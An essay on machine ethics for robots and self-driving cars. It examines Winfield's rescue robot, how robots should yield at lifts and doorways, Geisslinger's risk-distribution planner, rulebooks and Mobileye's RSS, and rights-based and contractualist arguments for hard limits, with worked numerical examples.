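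The researchers then added a second stand-in for a human, so that A had two robots to protect. In 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield explains in a blog post about the experiment, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), that A clearly had time to save one robot, but sometimes started towards one, detected the danger to the other and turned round. By then it was too late to save either.

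Winfield says the team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two people, partly because ethicists rather than engineers should decide on one. But avoiding the 14 failures didn't require a difficult moral decision. A utilitarian, an egalitarian and a contractualist would all prefer a robot that saves either person to one that lets both fall. The robot could pick a person at random, which would give each an equal chance, and switch only if the other option became much better, as with the threshold in MOBIL.

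Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove that a robot of this kind does what its designers intended. Their new version, written for a simulated five-by-five grid, explicitly ranked humans above robots. It first kept only the actions that were best for humans, then chose among those by what was best for robots. A program that checks every possible sequence of events confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It also confirmed that a human never fell into a hole if the robot had detected the danger and had a safe path to that person. It could not confirm that no human ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

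This kind of proof is useful to an outside judge because the physical experiment covered only 33 of the ways that two rescues could unfold. But it applies to the simplified grid rather than the original robots, and it shows only that the software follows the ranking, not that the ranking is right.

Dieter Vanderelst and Winfield later applied the method to humanoid robots, again with a robot standing in for the human. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments in which the software enabled the robot to keep the stand-in from harm. The earlier robot checked every point on a small grid, whereas the humanoid checked only a sample of its options, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018). Sampling saves time, but it can leave out an action that would prevent harm.

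Real people would also be harder to protect than these stand-ins. H had no reason to be near the hole and always swerved when A got in its way. A person might be a repair worker who knows about the hole, or might trip over the robot. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes the robot's ethics as consequentialist, meaning that it judges actions by their results, and notes that consequences are much easier to program than duties or virtues. But the robot counts only physical danger as a consequence. A defender of rights-based ethics would add that competent adults may take some risks without a machine blocking them. If there is time, a warning would often be better than a collision.

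### Lifts and doorways

Most conflicts between robots and people in buildings are about waiting. Suppose a delivery robot and a person reach a lift with room for only one of them, and the next lift comes in 40 seconds. If each second of the robot's time matters a fifth as much as the person's, the robot's wait counts as 8 seconds and the person's as 40, so the robot should let the person go first.

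The robot may also be doing something for another person. If a nurse can't do anything else until the robot arrives, its delay makes the nurse wait 40 seconds, and the two waits are equal. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine, it should probably take the lift. A rule that robots always yield to people would overlook the nurse, who isn't standing by the lift. But someone in a wheelchair can't take the stairs, and someone with a heavy load may find even a short wait difficult, so the robot should count their delay as a larger burden.

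In a busy building, a robot that always yields could also miss every lift until the rush ends. Each time the lift comes, one more person may be waiting, and the comparison is again 8 against 40. By the end of the rush, whoever ordered the delivery will have waited much longer than anyone at the lift. One solution is to let the robot's importance change over time, a possibility Butler and Egerstedt mention. If it starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 with each missed lift, it equals a person's after four missed lifts. A simpler solution is for the robot to join the queue and give up its place only to people with a special need. People already understand queues, and nobody has to guess how important the robot's errand is.

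At a doorway, the delay is usually only a second or two, so the robot should nearly always let a person through. How the robot yields matters more than the weight in its formula. If it stops in the doorway, it blocks the person. If it waits, starts forward and then waits again, the person may do the same, and the two can get stuck much as Winfield's robot did between its two rescues. The robot should stop well to one side and stay there until the person has passed.

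## Dividing risk among several people

A robot that gives up its place in a lift affects one or two people, who at most have to wait. A car's choice of path often changes the danger to several people at once, so its planner also has to divide that danger among them. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Keeping further from the truck makes the car's passengers safer but brings the car closer to the cyclist, who would suffer far more in a collision. A crash is unlikely in either case, but every position the car could take in the lane divides the risk in some way.

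Engineers have known this for some time. The same paper cites a 2014 Google patent that describes how a car might choose its lane position to minimise its own exposure to risk. It also notes that the European Union prohibited bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they increase the danger to pedestrians. A car's planning software can also shift risk onto pedestrians, but an inspector can't see this by looking at the car.

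### One choice, three principles

Suppose a self-driving car is preparing to pass a cyclist on a narrow road while another car is coming the other way. Its planner has three options. The table gives invented risks, in serious injuries per million such manoeuvres.

| Plan | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Sum | Differences | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
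| B: speed up and pass midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| C: slow down and pass wide | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The "Differences" column adds up the gaps between every pair of people. In plan C, for instance, the gaps are 1, 2 and 1.

A utilitarian would choose plan A, which has the lowest total risk. Someone who cared only about equality would choose plan B, where everyone faces the same risk. A follower of maximin would choose plan C, because nobody's risk is higher than 4.

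Plan B is worse than plan C for all three people. Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in "Equality or Priority?" (1991), where he named the problem it raises for egalitarians the *levelling-down objection*. If equality is good in itself, then making some people worse off is in one way an improvement when it increases equality, even if nobody gains. Most egalitarians reply that equality is only one of the things they value, so they can still reject plan B overall.

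Parfit contrasted equality with the *priority view*, which gives priority to the worst-off. A planner could follow this view by squaring each risk before adding them up. The totals are then 38 for plan A, 75 for plan B and 29 for plan C, so the planner chooses plan C. Squaring can never favour a plan that is worse for everyone. The designer still has to defend the choice of exponent, because any exponent below about 1.4 would favour plan A.

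### How the planner estimates risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that combines several of these principles. The journal Nature Machine Intelligence published the work in 2023, and the code is public. For each candidate movement, the planner gives every road user a risk:

risk = probability of a collision × harm

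A neural network forecasts where each road user will be and estimates how uncertain that forecast is. From this, the planner calculates the chance that each road user's outline will overlap with the car's. This calculation leaves out other sources of error, such as errors in the sensors' measurement of a cyclist's position.

To estimate harm, the planner first works out how much a collision would change each party's speed:

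change in A's speed = (B's mass ÷ combined mass) × relative speed

Suppose a 1,500 kg car runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, and the car is travelling 8 m/s faster. The cyclist's speed changes by 7.5 m/s and the car's by only 0.5 m/s. A second formula converts the change in speed into a number between 0 and 1:

harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × change in speed − c₂))

The formula gives the probability that a collision would cause at least a serious injury, so the risk is roughly each person's chance of being seriously injured. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. The constant c₂ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact.

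The scale doesn't distinguish between a death and a serious injury that the person survives, partly because Geisslinger and colleagues didn't want to rank death against a lifelong disability. They also left out age, gender and property damage. Even so, the crash records introduced a bias. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, the dissertation that developed the planner further, explains that impacts on the driver's side looked worse because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The researchers corrected this by treating both sides alike. But the planner has no information about how many people are in a vehicle, so it assigns one risk figure to a full minibus, just as it does to a car with only a driver.

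A plan lasts several seconds, and a collision with a cyclist could happen at any point in it. The planner uses the highest risk at any single moment, because adding up the risks at every moment would count much of the same danger repeatedly.

### The risk ceiling

Before comparing costs, the planner discards any plan that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, provided that at least one other plan stays below it. If overtaking a cyclist is too dangerous, the car stays behind, however much time overtaking would save. In the example, a maximum of 5.5 for any one person would rule out plan A, so even a utilitarian designer would have to choose plan C.

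If every plan is above the ceiling, the planner chooses among all of them by risk alone, ignoring speed and comfort. The car can therefore exceed the ceiling, unlike a hard limit.

Geisslinger and colleagues don't say how high the ceiling should be. They suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect people to demand considerably more safety from automated cars. In the dissertation's simulations, a ceiling reduced risk but hardly changed how the planner divided it. A ceiling on each manoeuvre also doesn't limit the total risk over many manoeuvres. A car that passes a hundred cyclists, with the risk to each just under the ceiling, creates almost a hundred times as much risk as one that passes a single cyclist, and a regular cyclist may be exposed to such risks many times.

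### Combining the principles

The planner scores the remaining plans by adding a risk cost to its costs for travel time and comfort. In the dissertation's version, the risk cost is

a × average risk + e × average difference + m × (largest harm)^γ − (a ÷ n) × sum of (r × risk)

The weights a, e and m set the importance of average risk, equality and the worst possible harm, and n is the number of road users. The power γ is 1 or more and shrinks the harm term, which would otherwise be much larger than the others. The last term is a discount for people responsible for the danger, where r is a person's share of responsibility, at least 0 and less than 1. The 2022 paper's formula mistakenly repeats the average-risk term in place of this discount, but its text describes the discount.

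The average and the discount combine into

a × average of ((1 − r) × risk)

If someone has a responsibility of 0.5, the average therefore counts only half of their risk. This depends on dividing the discount by n, the number of road users, which the 2022 paper doesn't do. Without that division, if there were three road users, each extra unit of this person's risk would add a third of a unit to the average and subtract half a unit through the discount, so the car would score better by endangering them. Geisslinger acknowledges the "substantial danger" of a discount that outweighs the other costs, and adds the division in his dissertation to prevent it.

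If nobody is at fault in the passing example and we ignore the harm term, equal weights on average risk and equality give plan A a score of 6.0, plan B 5.0 and plan C 4.3. Plan C has the lowest, and so best, score whenever the equality weight e is between one sixth and one and a half times the average-risk weight a, so the designer doesn't need very precise weights to get a sensible answer here.

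The combination can still level down. Raising the safest person's risk by one unit adds a/n to the cost through the average, but it also narrows the gap between that person and everyone else, which subtracts 2e/n. If e is more than half of a, the cost falls although nobody has gained. With equal weights, risks of 5, 5 and 5 have a cost of 5.0, while risks of 5, 5 and 1 have a cost of 6.3. The planner would therefore choose to put the third person in five times as much danger for no benefit to the others. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their 2022 tests. A designer can avoid this fault by keeping e below half of a, or by using the priority view instead of equality.

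Averaging also gives each person's risk less weight when more people are nearby. Suppose nine pedestrians are on the pavement, where they face no risk under any plan. Plan A's average risk falls from 2.7 to 0.7, because the planner now divides the same total by 12 instead of 3. The cyclist is in as much danger as before, but that danger counts only a quarter as much against the passenger's time. Geisslinger and colleagues average so that the cost stays in the same range however many people are nearby. A plain sum would give the cyclist the same protection on a busy street as on an empty one.

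### Weights from a survey

To find weights that people would accept, Geisslinger ran an online survey with nine questions, each offering two ways to divide risk between two people. In one sample question, the first option gave person 1 an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and kept person 2 safe. The second gave person 1 a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and person 2 a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both options, but the second divides it more equally and allows a more severe harm.

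After Geisslinger removed people who had clicked through too quickly, 247 participants remained. Their mean weights were 53.5% for average risk (a), 34.7% for the worst harm and 11.7% for equality (e). Because e is well below half of a, the planner doesn't level down with these weights unless it applies a large responsibility discount.

Some mixture of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants. Random answers would fit only about 7% of the time, so such mixtures describe these people's choices fairly well. But about 80% of them were men, and most were young and German. Individual weights also varied widely, and Geisslinger acknowledges that their average is a compromise rather than a consensus.

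Another problem is that a weight of 34.7% in the survey doesn't have the same influence in the car. The survey used chances such as 20% or 80%, while the chance of a collision in ordinary traffic is close to zero. Its calculations also used the worst harm at full size, whereas the planner reduces it by raising it to the power γ.

### The worst harm and the worst risk

The planner applies maximin to harm, not to risk, so its harm term ignores probability. Plan C had the smallest maximum risk in the passing example. But if plan C carried a one-in-a-billion chance of a slightly faster collision than plan A could cause, the harm term would favour plan A.

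Geisslinger and colleagues gave a more extreme example in their 2021 paper. In one option, one person has a 1% chance of a harm of 1 and a group of other people is safe. In the other, that person and everyone in the group are certain to suffer a harm of 0.99. Maximin applied to harm requires the second option, however large the group is. With 99 people in the group, the total expected harm rises from 0.01 to 99.

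In 2018, the philosopher Geoff Keeling objected to an earlier proposal to use maximin in crashes, partly because it gives too much weight to the worst-off person. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that each of their principles fails when used alone, and say that suitable weights can overcome Keeling's objections. That is plausible for any particular case, but they don't give a set of weights that overcomes them.

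In the original trolley case, killing one person and killing five have the same worst harm, and the differences between people add up to the same amount, so only the average-risk term favours saving the five. If the five would instead each suffer a harm of just 0.2, the total risk is the same in both options, but the equality and harm terms favour injuring the five over killing the one.

John Rawls is the usual source for maximin, which he used to judge a society's basic institutions. He wrote in "Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion" (1974) that it was not meant for small-scale situations. People who don't know the odds may have good reason to focus on the worst outcome, but a planner has estimated the odds. Minimising the largest risk to any one person would use those estimates and still protect the person in most danger.

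### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that didn't consider risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

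Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard planner did. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car to similar risk, but the ethical planner exposed others to significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The reduction in risk to pedestrians and cyclists was larger than the extra risk to the car.

The simulated crashes give weaker support. The total harm to other road users from collisions was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. If the estimates are wrong, a planner that divides estimated risk fairly may still distribute injuries unfairly.

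Geisslinger's dissertation also tested each principle alone in the same scenarios. Minimising average risk caused the least harm overall. The equality planner put more harm on the car and much less on pedestrians and cyclists. The maximin planner, which is supposed to protect the worst-off, produced the highest risks for the car and for everyone else. This is strong evidence against minimising harm without regard to probability, as that planner did, but weaker evidence against applying maximin to risk, which these simulations didn't test.

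Other vehicles followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so some collisions happened that a real driver would have prevented. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't usefully test the responsibility discount and left it out of both studies.

### Discounting the safety of people at fault

The planner can hold a road user responsible on three grounds.

- One is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each road user could reach without breaking the law or the laws of physics. If a predicted collision lies outside a cyclist's area, the cyclist counts as responsible for it.
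- Another is driving a motor vehicle. Drivers get a small share of responsibility whatever they do, because heavy, fast vehicles bring more danger to the road.
- The third is having had more room to avoid the collision, as a driver who runs into the back of another car usually has.

Holding people responsible for driving a motor vehicle favours pedestrians, and fits George Fletcher's argument that people should answer for risks greater than those others impose on them. Holding people responsible for breaking rules is more controversial, but there is a case for it. If a cyclist runs a red light and somebody has to face more danger as a result, it seems unfair to choose a pedestrian who was crossing legally. Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that holding rule-breakers responsible will discourage people from stepping in front of self-driving cars knowing that the cars will stop.

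The discount can change which plan the car chooses. With the survey's weights, and again leaving out the harm term, plan C in the passing example has a cost of 1.76 and plan A 1.82, so the car passes wide. If the cyclist has a responsibility of 0.5, the costs fall to 1.49 for plan C and 1.28 for plan A, so the car passes close and doubles the cyclist's risk from 3 to 6. Any responsibility above about 0.1 changes the decision. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exact values for different offences to later research.

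Geisslinger recognises that people may see the discount as a punishment, and says this isn't the aim. But a cyclist who forgot to signal would face extra danger without a hearing, and that danger would be unrelated to the fine a court would impose. Elizabeth Anderson made a similar point in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) about an uninsured driver who causes a crash by turning illegally. She argued that a theory of justice must be wrong if it allows rescuers to leave him to die at the roadside because the crash was his fault.

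The planner also can't distinguish between reasons for breaking a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues contrast a pedestrian who carelessly runs into the road with one who is running from an attacker. A small child who chases a ball into the road isn't to blame, but the planner ignores age, so it would treat the child like a careless adult. The dissertation adds the case of a driver who swerves to avoid a vehicle that the self-driving car can't see. The planner might assign this driver responsibility for a reasonable reaction.

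The formula is meant to decide who should bear a danger that somebody must bear. But the discount also lowers a person's risk relative to the costs for speed and comfort, so the car would slow down less readily for a jaywalker even when nobody else was in danger. The fix in the dissertation also doesn't fully prevent the car from lowering its total cost by endangering someone at fault. With the survey's weights, this can happen when that person has the lowest risk and a responsibility above about 0.56, because raising their risk then reduces the equality term by more than it increases the term for their discounted risk.

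A more defensible rule would consider responsibility only when choosing between endangering someone at fault and endangering someone who isn't. It would discount the risk to the person at fault only slightly, and would never treat a person's mistake as a reason to put them at more risk to save the passenger time.

### Whether the principles fit together

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, published in the same journal as the planner itself. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they object that some of the principles are taken out of context and can directly oppose each other.

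Both charges have some force. Rawls's own restriction on maximin is an example of lost context, and the principles do conflict, since each of the three led to a different plan in the passing example. But weights exist to settle conflicts, and people who hold several values have to balance them too. Justifying the weights is harder, because the principles don't determine how much each one should count. A utilitarian thinks the weight on equality should be zero and won't accept 11.7%.

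Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, but Geisslinger defends the choice of principles at length in his dissertation. He presents the planner as an engineering improvement on existing software and does not claim it is a complete ethical theory. He argues that each principle corrects cases where another gives a bad result.

In the dissertation, Geisslinger also explains why the planner leaves out other principles. The car can't ask for everyone's consent in advance because it replans ten times a second. If it chose at random, it would sometimes reject the plan it had judged best. Geisslinger excludes egoism and altruism because they depend on knowing which person is the car's passenger, whereas Rawls asked people to choose principles without knowing their own position. This is a reasonable argument against favouring the passenger, but it doesn't answer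 the objection to maximin, because Rawls's method alone doesn't establish that a car should ignore probabilities.

### Risk from other people's point of view

Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's own forecasts. Leon Tolksdorf and his co-authors point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that other road users have different information. For example, if a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, it may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout. But the other driver has had no warning and may be about to change lanes.

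Geisslinger's planner accounts for some differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. Its harm formula gives the lighter party a larger change in speed and treats cyclists differently from people in cars. The researchers overstate their case when they say the planner ignores such differences, but their criticism about information is sound.

Their planner estimates the risk for each pair of vehicles twice, once from the car's perspective and once from the other driver's. The second estimate rises when the other driver would find the car hard to predict. The planner can minimise its own risk (egoistic), the others' risk (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). In the terms used for delay, the weight on the others' risk is zero for the egoistic option, unlimited for the altruistic and one for the collective.

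The researchers ran 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions and the rest involved merging or recorded traffic on US Highway 101. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions stopped and let it pass. In a merge, the collective car sped up into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it well. When they couldn't, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back. So considering other people's viewpoints doesn't always make a car more cautious.

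Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Total risk has to be compared separately, because these percentages have different starting points. If the car's risk is 100 and another driver's is 50, an 8% rise adds 8 and an 8.4% fall removes only 4.2. In every reported comparison, total risk under the collective planner was equal to or lower than under the egoistic one, but the collective planner had an advantage because it was designed to minimise that total.

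The altruistic planner had the worst total risk. It put the car in much more danger than the collective planner did, without making other people consistently safer. At T-junctions, when other drivers were very uncertain about what it would do, it even came closer to the nearest vehicle on average than the egoistic car (3.6 m against 4.1 m). Even a designer who cares only about total risk therefore has good reason to count the passenger's risk as well as everyone else's.

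The size of the benefit is much less certain. As in Geisslinger's tests, the other vehicles didn't react to the car. A real driver might brake when the car pulled out, or become confused when it stopped. The researchers also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at one of three levels, and used the same level for every vehicle in a scenario. They therefore assigned the same uncertainty to a driver with a clear view of the car as to one who had it in a blind spot. A planner for real roads would need to estimate each driver's uncertainty, and the researchers say models for doing so are still at an early stage.

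### Where people would put the car

Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book on how to regulate such choices. In the review *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) takes the book's message to be that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save. An experiment in Germany shows what some members of the public would choose when the decision is about risk rather than certain death.

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed each participant a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Participants could move the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one road user made it more likely to hit that one, and a collision was least likely overall when the car was in the middle. A crash was always very unlikely, but it would kill everyone involved.

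On average, participants put the car midway between the other two cars when each of those carried one person, as they would if they cared only about avoiding collisions. When one car carried more people, they moved the car away from it and closer to the other. Each extra passenger shifted the position by about two steps, so a car with five people got roughly nine steps more room than a car with one. Participants accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to reduce the chance of a crash with more deaths.

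The results were very similar when participants imagined themselves inside the self-driving car. They would die in a collision on either side, so moving away from the middle raised their own risk. A follow-up test suggests they understood this, since 50 out of 57 people correctly identified the safest position for the passenger. The results seem to conflict with other research in which people want to buy cars that protect their passengers above all. But the participants in this experiment only had to imagine a small sacrifice, which is easier than making one.

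Participants left slightly more room for cyclists than for the driver of a car. Cyclists' greater vulnerability can't easily explain this, because every crash was fatal for everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl say that the lower risk cyclists impose on others could morally justify the extra room, but they don't claim that this was the participants' reason. The difference was not statistically significant at the usual level with one person on each side, but it was when the car on the other side carried four or five people.

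Krügel and Uhl started with a representative sample of 4,104 people, but only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly took part. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task was sensible, but the remaining participants may no longer represent the German population. They are probably better at following instructions and may differ in other ways too.

The two researchers suggest that software trained on a representative sample's choices could help build "aggregate consensus", which might make the risks acceptable. The experiment is evidence that people care about more than avoiding collisions. Designers can also use it to learn when a car's behaviour will seem strange or unfair. But averaging people's choices doesn't produce a consensus, because some of them disagree with the result. Someone who travels alone hasn't accepted extra danger just because most participants would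 move the car towards them.

Counting passengers is also controversial. John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that we have no duty to save five strangers rather than one, since each of them stands to lose only their own life. Utilitarians and many others reject this. But even if the numbers should count in one emergency, a rule that favours the larger group whenever a car positions itself in a lane will burden the same people repeatedly. Cyclists nearly always travel alone, and participants in the experiment moved the car closer to the cyclist as the number of people in the other car rose, despite the small bonus that cyclists received. Under this rule, somebody who cycles to work every day would bear more risk for years and would rarely be in the full car that benefits.

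## Limits that no benefit can outweigh

A planner that adds up everyone's costs will allow some extra danger to a cyclist if enough other people benefit. The main alternative is a *hard limit*, a condition that a movement must meet no matter how much benefit would come from breaking it.

Suppose a self-driving bus comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. It can wait ten seconds until the road widens, or squeeze past now and add 1 in 10 million to the cyclist's chance of being killed. At the US values used earlier ($21.80 an hour and $13.7 million per statistical life), the added risk is valued at $1.37 and each passenger's ten seconds at about 6 cents. A planner that compares the totals waits with 22 passengers but squeezes past with 23. People who think the cyclist's safety shouldn't depend on the number of passengers need a different kind of rule.

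### Three ways to build a limit

The simplest method is a constraint. Before comparing possible movements, the planner rules out any that break a condition, such as leaving the cyclist at least 1.5 metres of room. The bus then can't squeeze past, however many passengers it carries. MOBIL's braking limit works this way, and so does the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger's planner, unless every plan exceeds it. But a pure constraint can rule out every movement. If the cyclist swerves while the bus is alongside, every possible movement may leave less than 1.5 metres, and the planner then has no options in an emergency.

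Another method is a ranked list of rules. The planner compares movements by the top rule and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. If room for the cyclist ranks above travel time, no amount of time saved can make up for giving the cyclist less room. A ranked list always gives an answer, because the planner can choose the least bad movement even when every option is bad.

A designer can also assign a very large cost to the outcome to be avoided. This often has the same effect as a limit, but a benefit can still outweigh it. Suppose the designer sets the cost of killing a cyclist at $1 billion, about 73 times the official value. The planner multiplies that figure by the probability of killing the cyclist, so a small enough increase in danger adds little cost.

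| Cost of a death | Added chance of death | Price of squeezing past | Passengers needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13.7 million | 1 in 10 million | $1.37 | 23 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | $100 | 1,652 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | $1 | 17 |

No bus carries 1,652 people, so the large cost works as a limit in the original case. But if the added danger is 1 in a billion, 17 passengers are enough to outweigh it. An infinite cost doesn't work either. Every movement near a cyclist has some chance of killing them, so all these movements would have an infinite cost and the planner couldn't rank them.

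A finite penalty for danger can produce the same choices as a strict ranking that puts safety first if there is a smallest possible difference in danger and a largest possible gain, as with the whole-number danger scores for Winfield's robot. Estimates of collision risk have no smallest difference, so on the road, even under a very large penalty, a gain can outweigh a small enough increase in risk, which a strict ranking would never allow.

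### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the ranked lists of rules behind the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a movement breaks it, with zero for full compliance. If the rule for a 45 km/h speed limit recorded only whether the car had broken it, a car that had to speed briefly would have no reason to slow down again, so they suggest counting the time spent above the limit.

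Their rule for keeping clear of an obstacle is

violation = max(0, required clearance − actual clearance)

If the bus must leave at least 1.5 metres and squeezing past leaves 1 metre, the violation is 0.5 metres. Waiting has a violation of zero, so the bus waits. Two plans that both leave at least 1.5 metres tie under the rule, so the bus can take the faster one. The ranking is workable only because the rule has this threshold. Without it, a plan that left 3.01 metres would beat one that left 3.00, however much longer it took.

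The order of the rules changes what the car does. In one test, the car had to get past a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above staying in lane, it crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed too close to the vehicle. Designers can also leave two rules unranked, so a plan that favors either one is acceptable. Or they can give the two rules equal rank and combine them in a weighted sum, which allows trade-offs only between those two.

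A strict ranking can also go badly wrong. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared in the planner's model of the road, one in each lane about 12 metres ahead, and the car was going too fast to stop. When the collision rule treated all crashes alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to slow down and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault took priority over avoiding any others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. This crash was harder but not the car's fault, so under that ranking the car would have stayed in its lane however much harder the crash was.

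Censi and colleagues say nuTonomy's working software had about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. The only part of the ranking they treat as settled is that human safety comes first.

### A safe distance and a proper response

Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, created a set of limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical version of the *duty of care*, the legal duty to take reasonable care when an act could harm others. Under its five rules, a car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way, and it must be careful where visibility is poor and avoid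 a crash if it can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the vehicle behind must be able to stop in time even if the one in front brakes hard. The safe distance is

d = v_r × t + ½ × a × t² + (v_r + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − v_f² ÷ (2 × B)

or zero if that comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and t is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes that the rear vehicle accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes by at least b, while the front one brakes by at most B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear vehicle covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front one covers.

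Suppose the bus is travelling at 10 m/s and the cyclist at 5 m/s, and the bus takes half a second to respond. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses 1.4 m/s² for the acceleration and 4 m/s² for both braking figures. With those values, the safe distance is

5 + 0.2 + 14.3 − 3.1 = 16.4 metres

The formula compares where the two vehicles stop, so if the rear vehicle has better brakes, it can allow a gap too small to prevent a collision before they stop. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) work out this case in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Suppose a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² is following one at 15 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², and both start braking at once. The rear car needs a gap of at least 3.1 metres, because it gains that much on the front car before their speeds match. The formula would require no gap, because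 the rear car would stop after 25 metres and the front one after 28.

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when two road users are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Each then has a *proper response*. If the bus gets closer than 16.4 metres while directly behind the cyclist, it has half a second to react, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. The cyclist only has to avoid braking harder than the formula assumes. When the bus is alongside, the sideways distance must instead be large enough that both could drift towards each other during the response time, correct their course and still have a small gap between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if everyone always gave the proper response and the assumptions held.

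These formulas don't include the number of passengers, but choosing their parameters still involves a trade-off between safety and time. Two cars at 20 m/s need 13.7 metres between them if the front one can brake at 4 m/s², and 38.7 metres if it can brake at 8 m/s². A car that assumed the vehicle ahead could stop instantly would have to treat it as parked, and traffic could hardly move. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a balance between safety and usefulness that can differ from place to place.

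### What RSS leaves out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a stricter rule, under which a car could change lanes only if other drivers could carry on undisturbed, because such a car would block traffic. RSS therefore permits the car in the merge example to delay another driver by five seconds, provided the distances stay safe. *Algorithmic Ethics*, which translates RSS into a formal logic of duties, reads it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. A planner that follows RSS still needs a cost function to choose among the permitted movements.

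RSS also doesn't require a car to prevent every crash it could. Suppose a pedestrian is facing a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, and it isn't responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. A human driver who saw a child looking at a phone by the kerb might slow down anyway, but RSS doesn't require that. The fifth rule does require a car to take evasive action when someone else has failed to respond properly, but only once the situation is dangerous and only within the car's limits on braking and steering.

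A helpful act can also count as a violation. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that RSS can assign responsibility questionably when a vehicle departs from its proper response and other people benefit.

### Rights and complaints

Neither rulebooks nor RSS can show that a limit is morally justified. Rights-based and contractualist ethics offer two different arguments for one.

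Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights limit what people may do to each other, and that respecting them is different from minimizing violations. On this view, the cyclist has a right not to be endangered, and the time the passengers save can't outweigh it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends a weaker version, in which everyone has a provisional right not to be exposed to risk. In slides hosted by KTH, a Swedish university, he calls it a myth that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits. A total leaves out who bears the risk, whether they agreed to it and whether the arrangement is fair.

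The contractualist argument is about how to compare people's objections. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's.

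In the bus example, the cyclist's complaint is worth $1.37 and each passenger's is worth 6 cents, so the bus should wait even if it is carrying a thousand people. Squeezing past becomes acceptable when the added danger falls below about 1 in 226 million, because the cyclist's complaint is then weaker than a single passenger's. Designers can use this comparison to set a limit on added danger that depends on the largest gain to any one person, not on how many people gain. The limit would be much higher if a passenger were having a heart attack.

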